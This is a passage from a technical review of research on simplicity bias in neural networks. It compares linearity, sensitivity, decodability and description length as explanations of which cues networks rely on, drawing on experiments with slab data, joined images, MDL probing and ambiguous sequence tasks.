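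By the same calculation, if *x*₁ is ±γ with γ below 1, the best margin from *x*₁ alone is γ/(2√(1 + γ²)), which drops below 0.1 when γ is less than about 0.2. Below that value, a network that uses only the linear cue no longer has the largest margin. The condition γ ≥ 1 makes the gap on the linear coordinate at least twice as wide as the distance between the classes on the others. The theorem therefore explains a preference for linear cues with a wide gap, but does not show that a network prefers a linear cue regardless of its scale.

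Shah and colleagues prove a related result for a finite network trained on one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a constant number of training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates. They state that this holds even when the linear coordinate has a much smaller gap than the slab. But the theorem describes a network early in training, so it fits an explanation based on learning speed at least as well as one based on simplicity.

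The two papers also appear to disagree about margins, because they define the term differently. Shah and colleagues measure the distance from an input to the decision boundary. They argue that a large-margin classifier would use every cue, and they treat reliance on one cue as a failure to find such a classifier. Morwani and colleagues measure the network's output with the overall size of its weights held fixed, and in their theorem the maximum-margin network uses a single cue.

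Morwani and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem for the "lazy" regime, in which the weights hardly move during training. It covers one special dataset with γ of at least 7, and it guarantees only that the predicted label depends on the linear coordinate alone. They also tested real features by training a small network on the 2,048 outputs of a frozen ResNet-50. On the joined digits and vehicles, it scored 99.7%. When they kept one direction of each input and took everything else from another image, accuracy was still 94.2%. When they swapped only that direction, accuracy fell to 55.2%. The network's predictions thus depend almost entirely on one direction in 2,048, although the test does not show that this direction represents the digit. A cue that is linear in the ResNet's outputs may also be highly nonlinear in the pixels.

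### Data that no straight cut can separate

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop the assumption of a linear cue. They start a two-layer network from very small weights, so that its output is close to zero on every example. At that point every example has the same influence on the weights, and the units do not affect one another. Each unit's growth depends only on

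$$G(v)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i y_i\,(v\cdot x_i)_+$$

where *v* is the unit's input weights and *n* the number of examples. (The proofs use a slightly smoothed ReLU.) *G* measures how well the unit's response matches the labels. Units that line up with a direction where *G* is most extreme grow fastest, and the rest stay negligible. The number of such directions depends on the data and not on the width of the network. As the weights grow to a normal size, these units keep their directions, and the whole network behaves like a much smaller one with one unit per direction.

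*G* shows why the network learns the linear coordinate faster in the slab data. The size of *G* is about 0.14 along the linear coordinate and 0.02 along a 5-slab, so a unit pointing along a slab at first grows about six times more slowly than one pointing along the linear coordinate. The unit pointing along the slab also turns towards the linear coordinate, because every example it responds to pushes its weight on that coordinate in the same direction. Examples from different regions push its weight on the slab coordinate in opposite directions, and these pushes largely cancel.

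Tsoy and Konstantinov's result about the end of training covers only data with an XOR pattern, where one class clusters around two opposite points on the first axis and the other class around two opposite points on the second. Four directions dominate early in training, and in the limit the network depends only on those four. The result about the limit assumes that a four-unit network converges in a particular way, and they support this assumption with simulations and a partial proof. In a trained network of 4,096 units, almost all the units lined up with the four directions.

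The result extends the theory to nonlinear data, but it does not compare a simpler nonlinear cue with a more complex one, because XOR data of this kind contain only one rule to learn. The early mechanism carries over, favouring directions whose responses correlate best with the label. That correlation depends on the scale of a coordinate as well as the shape of the boundary.

### Whether a network trained on joined images uses the vehicle

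In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports networks that attend to the CIFAR half of the joined images. This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, but these networks were trained under a constraint.

The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions and ranks them by strength. Yunis calls the way these directions change during training "spectral dynamics". A four-layer perceptron trains normally on the joined images. Yunis then stores the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix and trains again from fresh weights, removing the stored directions from every update. Each round adds three more directions per matrix to the stored set, so later networks cannot use the features that earlier ones relied on.

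Yunis tests reliance with a true conflict test, replacing the digit with one from the other class. After the first, ordinary round of training, this swap gave an error close to 100%, while replacing the vehicle made no difference. In later rounds, replacing the vehicle produced errors above 60%, which shows that the networks had started to use it, but they also made more mistakes on ordinary validation images. The thesis therefore confirms Shah and colleagues' result on reliance for normal training, and adds that the same architecture can learn the vehicle cue once training blocks the directions used to read the digit. Neither Muon, a recent optimiser that gives more weight to minor directions, nor a version of the method that ignored the matrix structure had this effect.

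Yunis also tested representation by training a linear probe to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. The probe scored 65.1% on networks from early rounds and 69.3% on networks from late rounds, where chance is 50%. The gap of 4.2 points is only slightly larger than the spread of the late figure (±3.9 points). The 65.1% is also not evidence that ordinary training teaches a network anything about vehicles, because the early group includes rounds after the first, and even untrained layers pass on some of the information in their input.

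Tsoy and Konstantinov ran a clearer test of representation with all ten digits and all ten CIFAR classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph, then fitted a linear classifier to its last layer using images with random pairings. The classifier identified the digit about 99% of the time and the photograph's class at most about 45%. Chance is 10%, and a ResNet-18 trained on the photographs alone reached about 90%. A network that relies on the digit therefore retains some information about the photograph, but much less than it could have learned. Between epochs 64 and 256, the 45% accuracy on photographs fell by about eight percentage points, which fits the prediction that long training erases unused features. The drop disappeared when they removed the penalty on large weights in the linear classifier, so the information may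 have weakened without being lost.

### Changing the activation function

The theory above is about ReLU networks, but Shah and colleagues found the same preference for linear cues with other activation functions. They tested ReLU, two close variants of it and tanh, an S-shaped function, each with three optimisers. In every case, randomising the simplest cue reduced the ranking score to between 0.495 and 0.502. Dropout, stronger weight decay and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size made no difference.

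These results are compatible with Teney and colleagues' finding that a different activation function can lead networks to learn more complex functions. Shah and colleagues compared a few standard activation functions, which may all share a bias towards simple functions. Their measure of reliance was also already at its limit, so it would not have shown a change that weakened the bias without overturning it. Teney and colleagues' complexity score, taken along lines between training examples, can detect a smaller shift. Their result means that the preference for simple functions depends partly on the architecture, so a theorem about ReLU units cannot establish it for neural networks in general. Their activation functions are worth testing on the slab data, because a network can learn a more complex function overall without relying on the slabs.

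### Linearity or something that goes with it

The joined images are poor evidence about linearity because every measure predicts that the network will adopt the digit. Shah and colleagues call the digit simple by analogy with the linear coordinate, but they did not count the linear pieces that either half of the image needs. A weighted sum of a few central pixels should nearly separate the digits, since a 0 has a hole where a 1 has a stroke. But that rule is also short to describe and insensitive to most pixels, and the digit should be easier for a network to decode and faster to learn than the difference between a car and a truck.

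The slab data are more informative, particularly the set with no linear cue. In that set, networks relied on the 5-slab and ignored the 7-slabs as completely as they had ignored 5-slabs in favour of a linear coordinate. The number of linear pieces can explain this result, but a bias towards linear rules cannot, because neither cue is linear.

Gap width does not fully explain the preference for simpler cues either. Another dataset had ten 5-slabs with an effective margin of 0.05 and ten 7-slabs with an effective margin of 0.15, so the simpler cues had much narrower gaps. Shah and colleagues used adversarial training, which alters the training inputs to provoke mistakes and should therefore favor cues with wide gaps. The networks became somewhat more robust by combining several 5-slabs, but they still ignored the 7-slabs.

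When the researchers started with a network that already used the complex cue, 7-slabs, and then introduced a linear coordinate, the network came to use both. When they first mixed its weights half and half with random ones, it stopped using the slabs altogether. The order of learning therefore matters, but the linear cue can displace one that the network has already learned.

These cues have nearly the same description length. After the random rotation, a linear cue and a slab each need 50 weights to specify their direction. A 5-slab needs three more cut-offs than the linear coordinate, and placing each one inside a gap of 0.2 on a range of 2 takes about 3.3 bits, or about ten bits in total. But any of the 49 slabs is sufficient, which saves 5.6 bits in specifying one. That leaves a difference of four or five bits, and the difference between the 5-slab and the 7-slabs is about one bit. A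 change of description language could reverse gaps this small, so program length gives no good reason to expect the networks to adopt the same cue every time, as they did.

Sensitivity predicts which cue a network adopts, but its predictions on the slab data can't be distinguished from those of linearity. On a single coordinate, the label changes at every cut, so the cue with fewer linear pieces is always the one whose label changes less often.

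## How easily a cue can be read from the network before training

Decodability, unlike linearity and sensitivity, depends on the network that has to compute the cue. Hermann and Lampinen asked whether differences in decodability before training predict which cue the network favours afterwards.

### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen created 100,000 images of single objects, covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They probed an upper layer of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, using images in which the three properties varied independently. Colour was the easiest to decode, with perfect accuracy at AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape came next, then texture, both with accuracy well above the chance level of 14.3%.

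They then trained networks on images in which two of the properties always went together and the third was unrelated to the label. When shape and colour went together, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained network, and shape much less well. When shape and texture went together, shape was easier to decode than texture. Both architectures thus kept the order found before training. The less decodable cue was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

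Hermann and Lampinen ran the first probe before training, so its score was a real prediction, but only of another probe score. They did not test the trained image networks on images in which the cues conflict, so the result is about which cue a network represents best, and which cue it relies on can only be inferred. Two pairs of cues are also a small test, since random guessing would get both right one time in four.

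### An easy cue that is wrong more often

Their experiment on bit strings does measure reliance. They trained a five-layer perceptron on 256 strings with two competing cues, a linear cue of varying predictivity and an XOR cue that was right 90% of the time. To measure how much the network relied on one cue, they tested it on strings where the other was uninformative.

The two cues err independently, so when they disagree, the XOR cue is more likely to be right if the linear cue is less than 90% accurate. The most accurate classifier would then use only the XOR cue. The network relied on the XOR cue when the linear cue was nearly useless, which shows that it could learn XOR from this amount of data. But when the linear cue was 80% accurate, the network relied more on that cue and lost up to ten points of accuracy.

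Hermann and Lampinen followed the network through training with the linear cue at 65%. Before training, a probe decoded the linear cue with about 75% accuracy and the XOR cue only at chance. The network learned the linear cue first, and its use of that cue and the probe's accuracy on it both rose sharply. Both declined as the network learned XOR, though not to chance. Even at the end of training, the network used the XOR cue less than 80% of the time.

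Initial decodability therefore predicted which cue the network would learn first, and a large enough gap in predictivity then reversed the order. An account based on learning speed would predict the same early lead. It could also explain why the lead lasts at 80% but not at 65%, if the errors left by the easy cue drive the network to learn the harder one.

A probe could read the linear cue from these networks fairly well even when the cue was useless for the task, so a good probe score did not show that a network was using it. The XOR cue could be read reliably only when the network was using it. A nonlinear probe given eight times as many examples as the network had seen did little better.

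### Making a cue more available without changing the rule

An XOR cue differs from a linear one in both decodability and linearity, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of decodability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by giving both cues the same rule and varying only how strongly each appears in the input. This changes a cue's availability, their term for how easily a network can extract it, regardless of how often the cue is right.

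Each example starts with two numbers, *z*_s for the "shortcut" cue and *z*_c for the "core" cue. Both have a bell-shaped distribution centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and the sign of each number is a guess at the label. A larger μ separates the classes better, so μ sets the predictivity. A μ of 1.28 makes the sign right 90% of the time, and a μ of 1.04 makes it right 85% of the time. The input is then

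$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where *w*_s and *w*_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut louder without making it any more informative. The researchers could also reduce a cue's availability by passing it through a stack of random nonlinear layers, which they call nesting.

The two cues are correlated within each class, so even an ideal classifier makes some use of the shortcut. To find out how much a network overuses it, Hermann and colleagues test the network on a 30 × 30 grid of values of *z*_s and *z*_c and compute

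$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

where *n* is 900 and ŷ is the network's answer, coded 0 or 1. A network that follows only the shortcut scores +1, one that follows only the core cue scores −1, and one that weighs them equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the best linear classifier. With the shortcut at 85% and the core cue at 90%, for example, the best classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times as much weight, because the correlation makes much of the shortcut's information redundant.

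When both cues were right 90% of the time, an eight-layer perceptron preferred the one with the larger amplitude. With enough amplification, it preferred this cue, the shortcut, even when the other was more predictive. When the shortcut had 64 times the other cue's amplitude and was right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased toward it. In a separate test where both cues were equally predictive, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks with linear units, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. As expected, networks also preferred a cue nested behind fewer random layers to one nested behind more.

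Neither linearity nor program length can explain the amplification results, because each cue is the sign of a single linear coordinate and multiplying a coordinate by 64 adds almost nothing to a program's length. Sensitivity can explain them if it means the response to input changes of a fixed size, because a network needs only small weights to read an amplified cue, and small weights keep that response small. Learning speed can also explain them, because amplifying a cue produces larger gradients.

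### What the kernel theory explains

Hermann and colleagues support the contrast between linear and nonlinear networks with a theory of very wide networks. Training such a network is approximately the same as fitting a fixed kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. They ask how much the shape of the fitted function changes when one cue becomes slightly louder, and they use the derivatives of that change as the network's sensitivity to the cue. For a linear network, the two cues always have equal sensitivity. For a ReLU network, the first difference is proportional to

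$$a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

with a positive factor in front, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the amplifications. The network is thus biased towards the cue with the larger product of amplification and class separation. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time would overtake a core cue that is right 90% of the time once it was 1.24 times as loud.

The formula gives a clean trade-off between predictivity and availability, but it explains the experiments poorly. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative, so it is tiny when loudness changes only slightly. The derivation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic and assumes that each class has almost no spread.

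The linear half of the theory has a more basic problem, because its sensitivity measure is not the shortcut bias of the experiments. Rewritten in terms of the original cues, the theory's linear network computes a multiple of

$$a_1^2\mu_1 z_1+a_2^2\mu_2 z_2$$

If two cues are equally predictive but one is amplified four times as much, it gets 16 times the weight, which would count as a large shortcut bias on the grid. This network is still unbiased in the theorem's sense because further amplification only multiplies its output by a constant. Linear networks did well in the experiments for a simpler reason. The experiments used squared error, and with enough training, a linear model fitted this way reaches the same boundary as the best linear classifier, however much the cues are amplified.

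### Backgrounds, birds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues first tested availability in images by drawing a circle and a square on each image, with each shape's colour as one cue. They treated a shape's size in pixels as its availability. When both colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the colour of the circle if it was larger than the square. A circle four times the size of the square kept an advantage even when its colour was less predictive.

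Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. The same happened with portraits labelled "attractive" or not, where smiling was the secondary cue. The researchers conclude from this excess reliance that the background and the smile are more available than the cues they compete with.

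That conclusion defines availability by its effect, so it cannot explain the effect. The next experiment is better evidence because it changes the background directly. Networks classified more conflict images by the bird when the bird was enlarged or when the background was partly removed, turned grey, blurred or made noisy. The same happened with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which only the last layer was new. For that network, the background's availability must come from features that existed before the new task.

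### Turning decodability into bits

A probe's accuracy is a coarse measure of how easily a cue can be read, because probes for two cues may both reach 99% even if one needs ten examples and the other needs thousands. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure the number of bits needed to send the cue's values to someone who already has the network's activations.

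One of their two methods is the prequential code, which they apply to frozen activations. The sender transmits the first *t*₁ labels at the full price of log₂ *K* bits each, for *K* possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels, use the probe's predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_i(\text{labels in block }i+1\mid\text{their activations})$$

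where *p*ᵢ is the probe after block *i* and *S* is the number of blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If the probe learns the cue from the first ten and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, the code uses 10 bits for the first ten labels and 0.0145 bits for each of the other 990, about 24 bits in all. If the probe stays at chance for the first 500 labels and then reaches the same 0.99, the code is about 507 bits long, although the final accuracy is the same.

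The second method treats the probe's weights as uncertain and adds the number of bits needed to describe them to the number needed to describe the labels, so a cue that needs finely tuned weights gets a higher total. Voita and Titov found that the two methods give consistent results.

The main test used ELMo, an early pre-trained language model. One probe had to recover each word's part of speech, and another had to recover a tag randomly assigned to that word. At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because it could memorise the tag for each word. But the prequential code was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits).

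### Predicting which cue fine-tuning adopts

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, use this code to predict which cue a model relies on. In their experiments, a "target" cue always gives the right label, and a "spurious" cue accompanies it in training. They divide the code length of the spurious cue by that of the target, so a ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. They also vary the share of disambiguating examples, which contain the spurious cue without the target. The target never appears alone in training.

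In the synthetic version, an LSTM reads ten numbers, and the spurious cue is the presence of the number 2. The researchers paired it with four targets:

| Target cue | Code length, thousands of bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 is present | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last | 397.64 | 0.001 |

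With the easy target, the network made no errors on test sequences that contained only the spurious cue once disambiguating examples made up 0.1% of the training set. With the hardest target, it still made errors when disambiguating examples made up a large part of the training set.

The last two code lengths are longer than the 200,000 bits needed to send the 200,000 labels without a probe. Lovering and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the early, small blocks overfit and then predict badly. An LSTM with this much trouble learning that the first number equals the last may fail to adopt the cue because it cannot learn it well enough, which is different from preferring another cue. The ratios also form two groups, one just above 1 and one close to 0, so the synthetic data hardly test whether intermediate ratios predict intermediate reliance.

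The sentence data cover more of that range. Lovering and colleagues wrote grammars for 20 datasets in which a model must tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one, the target is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious cue is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. They fine-tuned four pre-trained models, T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and compared them with an LSTM that had only pre-trained word vectors. Across the synthetic and sentence data, they report statistically significant correlations between a model's use of the target and two predictors, relative extractability and the share of disambiguating examples. The easier the target was to extract, the fewer disambiguating examples a model needed. These correlations show that the predictors carry information about a model's reliance on the target, but not that they determine it.

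T5 and BERT did well on the whole test set, while the LSTM struggled with many of the same tasks. Code length can predict such a difference between networks trained on the same sentences because it depends on what a network learned in pre-training, whereas a measure based only on the cues cannot. The LSTM may also have struggled partly because it was unable to learn some of the tasks.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with rewards instead of labels. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review with positive text when the prompt contained the target cue and with negative text when it did not. With no disambiguating examples, average reward on conflict prompts rose with the relative extractability of the target. The share of disambiguating prompts needed for high reward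 on prompts with only the spurious cue was 1%, 5% and 50% for three progressively harder targets.

The 50% figure may not show that the model had adopted the target. At that level, its reward also fell sharply on prompts with both cues, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. That policy earns full reward whenever the target is absent, including on every prompt with only the spurious cue. Results on prompts with only the target were mixed. The researchers also excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither cue, so their results cover only runs in which it succeeded on those prompts.

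Code length predicts which cue a network relies on only if it is measured for each cue separately. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, scored two pre-training datasets by how well a small transformer compressed them. The first contained long, regular patterns irrelevant to the later task, and the second contained more of the relevant pattern. The transformer compressed the first better every time, but in two of three runs the second gave higher probe accuracy on the task after the background patterns had changed. This counts against using a network's overall compression to predict which cue it will use, but not against Lovering and colleagues, because they measure each cue separately and Li's outcome is itself a probe score.

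### Strong representations of easy cues

Probing a network after training can mislead about how much the network relies on a cue, even when the probe is accurate. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes networks trained to report two cues through separate outputs, so that neither cue could replace the other. One cue was a single bit and the other was the parity of four bits. The networks reached perfect test accuracy on both, but the single bit explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning parity.

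The researchers checked that the output depended on both representations. Moving the activations along the direction for one cue reversed the network's answer about that cue on every example without changing its answer about the other. Reversing the parity answer took a smaller shift because parity accounted for less of the variation in the activations. When the researchers kept only the two strongest directions of variation, accuracy on the single bit stayed perfect, but accuracy on parity fell to chance. Judging reliance by how much of the variation a cue explains would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network hardly used parity.

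A linear probe with no penalty on large weights can still read a weak but clean signal, which probably explains why the penalty mattered in Tsoy and Konstantinov's test on joined images.

Easy cues do not always dominate. ResNets trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour fastest. Convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let a signal skip layers) favoured colour. When networks were trained on parity first, the gap between the two bit cues narrowed but did not close. How strongly a network represents a cue thus depends on its architecture and training history, even when it uses all the cues equally well.

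Removing a network's reliance on a cue can make the cue easier to read from the network. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used code length to measure how easily a probe could extract two known biases from language models, and found that debiasing made extraction easier.

### Which measurements came before training

A probe score is a prediction of reliance only if it comes before training on the competing cues and the outcome is a test of reliance. Few of these experiments meet both conditions:

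| Source | Measure of the cue | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen, images | accuracy of a linear probe | before training | accuracy of a linear probe |
| Hermann and Lampinen, bit strings | accuracy of a linear probe | before training | reliance |
| Hermann and colleagues | none; availability set through the data | – | reliance |
| Lovering and colleagues | code length, with all weights free to change | before fine-tuning | reliance |
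| Cruz and colleagues | code length | before fine-tuning | reward on conflict prompts |
| *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* | share of variance in the activations | during and after training | none; both cues always needed |

Voita and Titov freeze the network and train only a probe, but Lovering and colleagues let every weight change while they compute the code length. Their score therefore measures how few examples the whole network needs to learn each cue from its starting point, which is not quite the same as how easily the cue can be read before training. This is close to learning speed, counted in examples instead of training steps, so the score's success supports a theory based on learning speed about as much as one based on decodability.

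Only the bit-string experiment both probes a frozen, untrained network and directly tests which cue a network relies on, and linearity and decodability predict the same result for its cues. Hermann and colleagues' amplified cues would separate the two measures, since both cues are linear, but nobody has reported probing untrained networks for them. If the more strongly amplified cue were easier to decode, by a margin that predicted the shortcut bias across depths and activation functions, that would be much stronger evidence for decodability than any result so far.

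## Description length and why it is rarely tested directly

Lovering and colleagues used a code length that depends on the network. Arguments that training favours goals that are short to state rely on something closer to Kolmogorov complexity, which is independent of the network. Researchers have good reasons for seldom testing that kind of length directly.

### What stands in the way

To show that one cue has a shorter program than another, an experimenter needs an upper limit on the length of the first cue's shortest program and a lower limit on the second's. Any working program gives an upper limit. Lower limits are harder to establish because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, and the counting argument covers only typical members of a large family, such as a threshold function drawn at random. It guarantees no lower limit for natural cues such as an object's shape or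 texture.

The choice of language causes a separate problem. If *U* and *V* are two programming languages, then for every function *f*

$$K_U(f)\le K_V(f)+c$$

where *c* is the length of a program in *U* that runs programs written in *V*. This constant matters most for short cues. Suppose that majority takes 40 bits in some language and the XOR of two particular bits takes 30. Adding a built-in instruction for majority might cut its cost to 10 bits while adding one bit to XOR, and the order of the two cues reverses.

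With images, nearly all the program goes into extracting the cue from the pixels. In the example of three colours and three shapes, there are six ways to pair the colours with the labels, so the rule takes log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits once the program has the colour. The rule for shape takes exactly the same. Any difference in length must come from the code that finds the colour or the shape, and nobody knows the shortest such code for photographs. (Language is easier in this respect, because researchers can write out competing grammars in full and compare their probabilities.)

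To work around this problem, some researchers show that networks favour compressible functions in general, without making particular cues compete. Others replace program length with a quantity they can measure by training networks.

### Random networks and compressible functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks with random weights and no training. They start from a result in algorithmic information theory that limits the probability *P*(*f*) that random weights produce the function *f*:

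$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here *K̃* is a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. Any bias a network has must stay within this limit, but the result does not prove that a network is biased.

To look for a bias, they used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. This network can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions of seven bits. They drew up to 10^10 sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns a compression algorithm finds in the string. Every function that appeared frequently had low complexity. They estimated from the shape of the distribution that the probabilities of individual functions span 39 orders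 of magnitude.

Lempel–Ziv complexity can differ greatly from program length. With the inputs in numerical order, the formula used by Valle Pérez and colleagues gives 21 bits for the function that copies the first input bit and about 91 for the parity of all seven, although both have one-line programs. If the inputs are instead listed so that each differs from the next in a single bit, the parity string becomes 010101… and its complexity drops to 21. The researchers acknowledge that the order of the inputs can matter but expect the effect to be negligible for simple orderings. Parity is a counterexample, since a short program can generate either ordering.

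The experiment also doesn't separate description length from other complexity measures. A function's probability fell as its Lempel–Ziv complexity rose, but it also fell with the size of the smallest Boolean expression and with two measures of sensitivity. In a related test on seven-bit functions that output 1 half the time, trained networks generalised worse on more complex targets, whether complexity was measured by Lempel–Ziv or by a sensitivity measure. The result for a convolutional network on 1,000 photographs is not direct evidence about description length, because the researchers measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which reflects sensitivity.

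The limit on *P*(*f*) prevents a complex function from having a high probability, but a function with a one-line program can still have a tiny probability, as parity may.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, went on to study trained networks. Using tanh units let them weaken the bias towards simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. They trained both versions from 1,000 starting points until the networks fitted 64 of the 128 possible inputs. The version with narrow starting weights usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the other usually learned a more complex one and made many more mistakes on simple targets.

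They explain the difference by the number of functions of complexity *K*, which grows roughly as 2^*K*. In the narrow version, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^−*K*, so the two effects cancel and the network is about as likely to start with low complexity as with high. In the wide version, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that the network nearly always starts with one of them.

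This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the bias and found that the network learned something different. But wide starting weights put a tanh network in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Widening the weights therefore affects sensitivity as well as compressibility.

Neither paper makes two cues compete. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the labels come from one target function, and the outcome is the complexity of the function the network learns. But they argue that, to a first approximation, training picks a function that fits the data with a probability proportional to *P*(*f*). This implies that if two cues both fit the training set and *P*(*f*) is proportional to 2^−*K*, a cue with a program ten bits shorter should win about a thousand times as often. An experiment could test this by making parity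 compete with an arbitrary threshold function.

### Four ambiguous sequence tasks

*What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) does compare particular rules. The researchers trained networks to turn one sequence of symbols into another, using extremely small, ambiguous training sets, often of a single example, and tested which of several rules the networks had adopted.

| Task | Training data | Rules that fit |
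|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | *l* copies of "a" become *l* copies of "b" | match the length of the input; always output *l* copies |
| Add or multiply | *l* copies of "a" become 2*l* copies of "b" | add *l*; double; always output 2*l* copies |
| Hierarchical or linear | four strings such as "aaaabaaaa", which becomes "b" | output the middle symbol; output the fifth symbol |
| Compose or memorise | 40 symbols with their translations, some also preceded by "thrice" and translated three times over | repeat the translation three times; ignore "thrice" |

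They tested an LSTM with an attention mechanism (which lets the network look back at individual inputs), an LSTM without one, a convolutional network and a transformer. They trained each network from 100 random seeds. The next table gives the share of runs that followed one rule perfectly on all the test inputs, for the longest or largest training sets.

| Network | Count or memorise (*l* = 40) | Add or multiply (*l* = 20) | Hierarchical or linear | Compose or memorise (36 "thrice" examples) |
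|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | count, 100% | double, 94% | hierarchical, 5% | neither |
| LSTM with attention | count, 99% | double, 98% | hierarchical, 30% | neither |
| Convolutional network | memorise, over 90% | memorise, 100% | linear, 100% | compose, 75% |
| Transformer | memorise, over 97% | memorise, 100% | hierarchical, 69% | memorise, 82% |

The LSTMs' choice depended on the length of the training example. No LSTM run followed the counting rule perfectly when the example had ten copies of "a" instead of 40. In the add-or-multiply task, the LSTM without attention added in 95% of runs when *l* was 10 and doubled in 94% when *l* was 20. Changing the network size or the dropout rate reversed a preference in only three of 136 settings, though the choice between the hierarchical and linear rules depended strongly on dropout.

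The share of perfect runs can't show which rule a network prefers when no run is perfect, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured the description length of each rule with a prequential code. They first trained the network on the ambiguous examples, then used it to encode the test outputs that one rule would give, retraining it from scratch as each new example or small block arrived. They repeated this for each rule and took the one with the shorter code as the network's preference. For the LSTM without attention at *l* = 40, the code took 0.01 nats for counting and 97.51 for memorising (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The measure also detects weaker preferences. When only six of the 40 symbols came with a "thrice" example, the convolutional network never followed either rule perfectly, but the code took 30 nats for memorising and 132 for composing.

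They conclude that a network facing ambiguous data is more likely to follow the rule with the shorter description. But this measure is partly a conflict test itself, because a network already trained on the ambiguous data encodes the first test outputs. They point out that if all the test outputs arrived in a single block, the code length would be the trained network's loss on them. A code length of 0.01 nats for counting therefore means the network already counts. The method measures a preference more finely than accuracy does, but it can't predict one.

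The behavioural results are more useful as evidence about program length. Given the same four strings, the convolutional network adopted the linear rule and the transformer tended towards the hierarchical one. No complexity measure that ignores the network can predict both choices. Program length also does not easily explain the effect of *l*. A program that always outputs *l* copies must store *l*, which takes log₂ *l* bits, so going from 10 copies to 40 makes it only two bits longer. Those two bits could change an LSTM's choice from memorising to counting only if the two programs were already almost equally long.

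### The smallest network that fits each cue

Scimeca and colleagues measured their stand-in for program length separately from the competition between cues. In the competition, they trained networks on drawn shapes that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, and all four cues predicted the label perfectly in training. For each cue, they also trained ResNet-20 networks of different widths on images labelled by that cue alone. Their stand-in was the number of parameters in the smallest network with less than 1% training error.

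They also measured how stable a network's use of each cue is. They took a network that used a given cue, added a random change to its weights, and trained it again for 50 epochs on the ambiguous data. The size of that cue's "basin of attraction" is the largest change after which the retrained network still used the same cue.

| Cue | Parameters in the smallest network | Rank in ResNet-20's preferences | Rank by size of basin |
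|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The networks' preferences follow the parameter counts exactly. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks preferred scale. This match is modest evidence, because every measure predicts that colour comes first, and the other three cues have only six possible orders.

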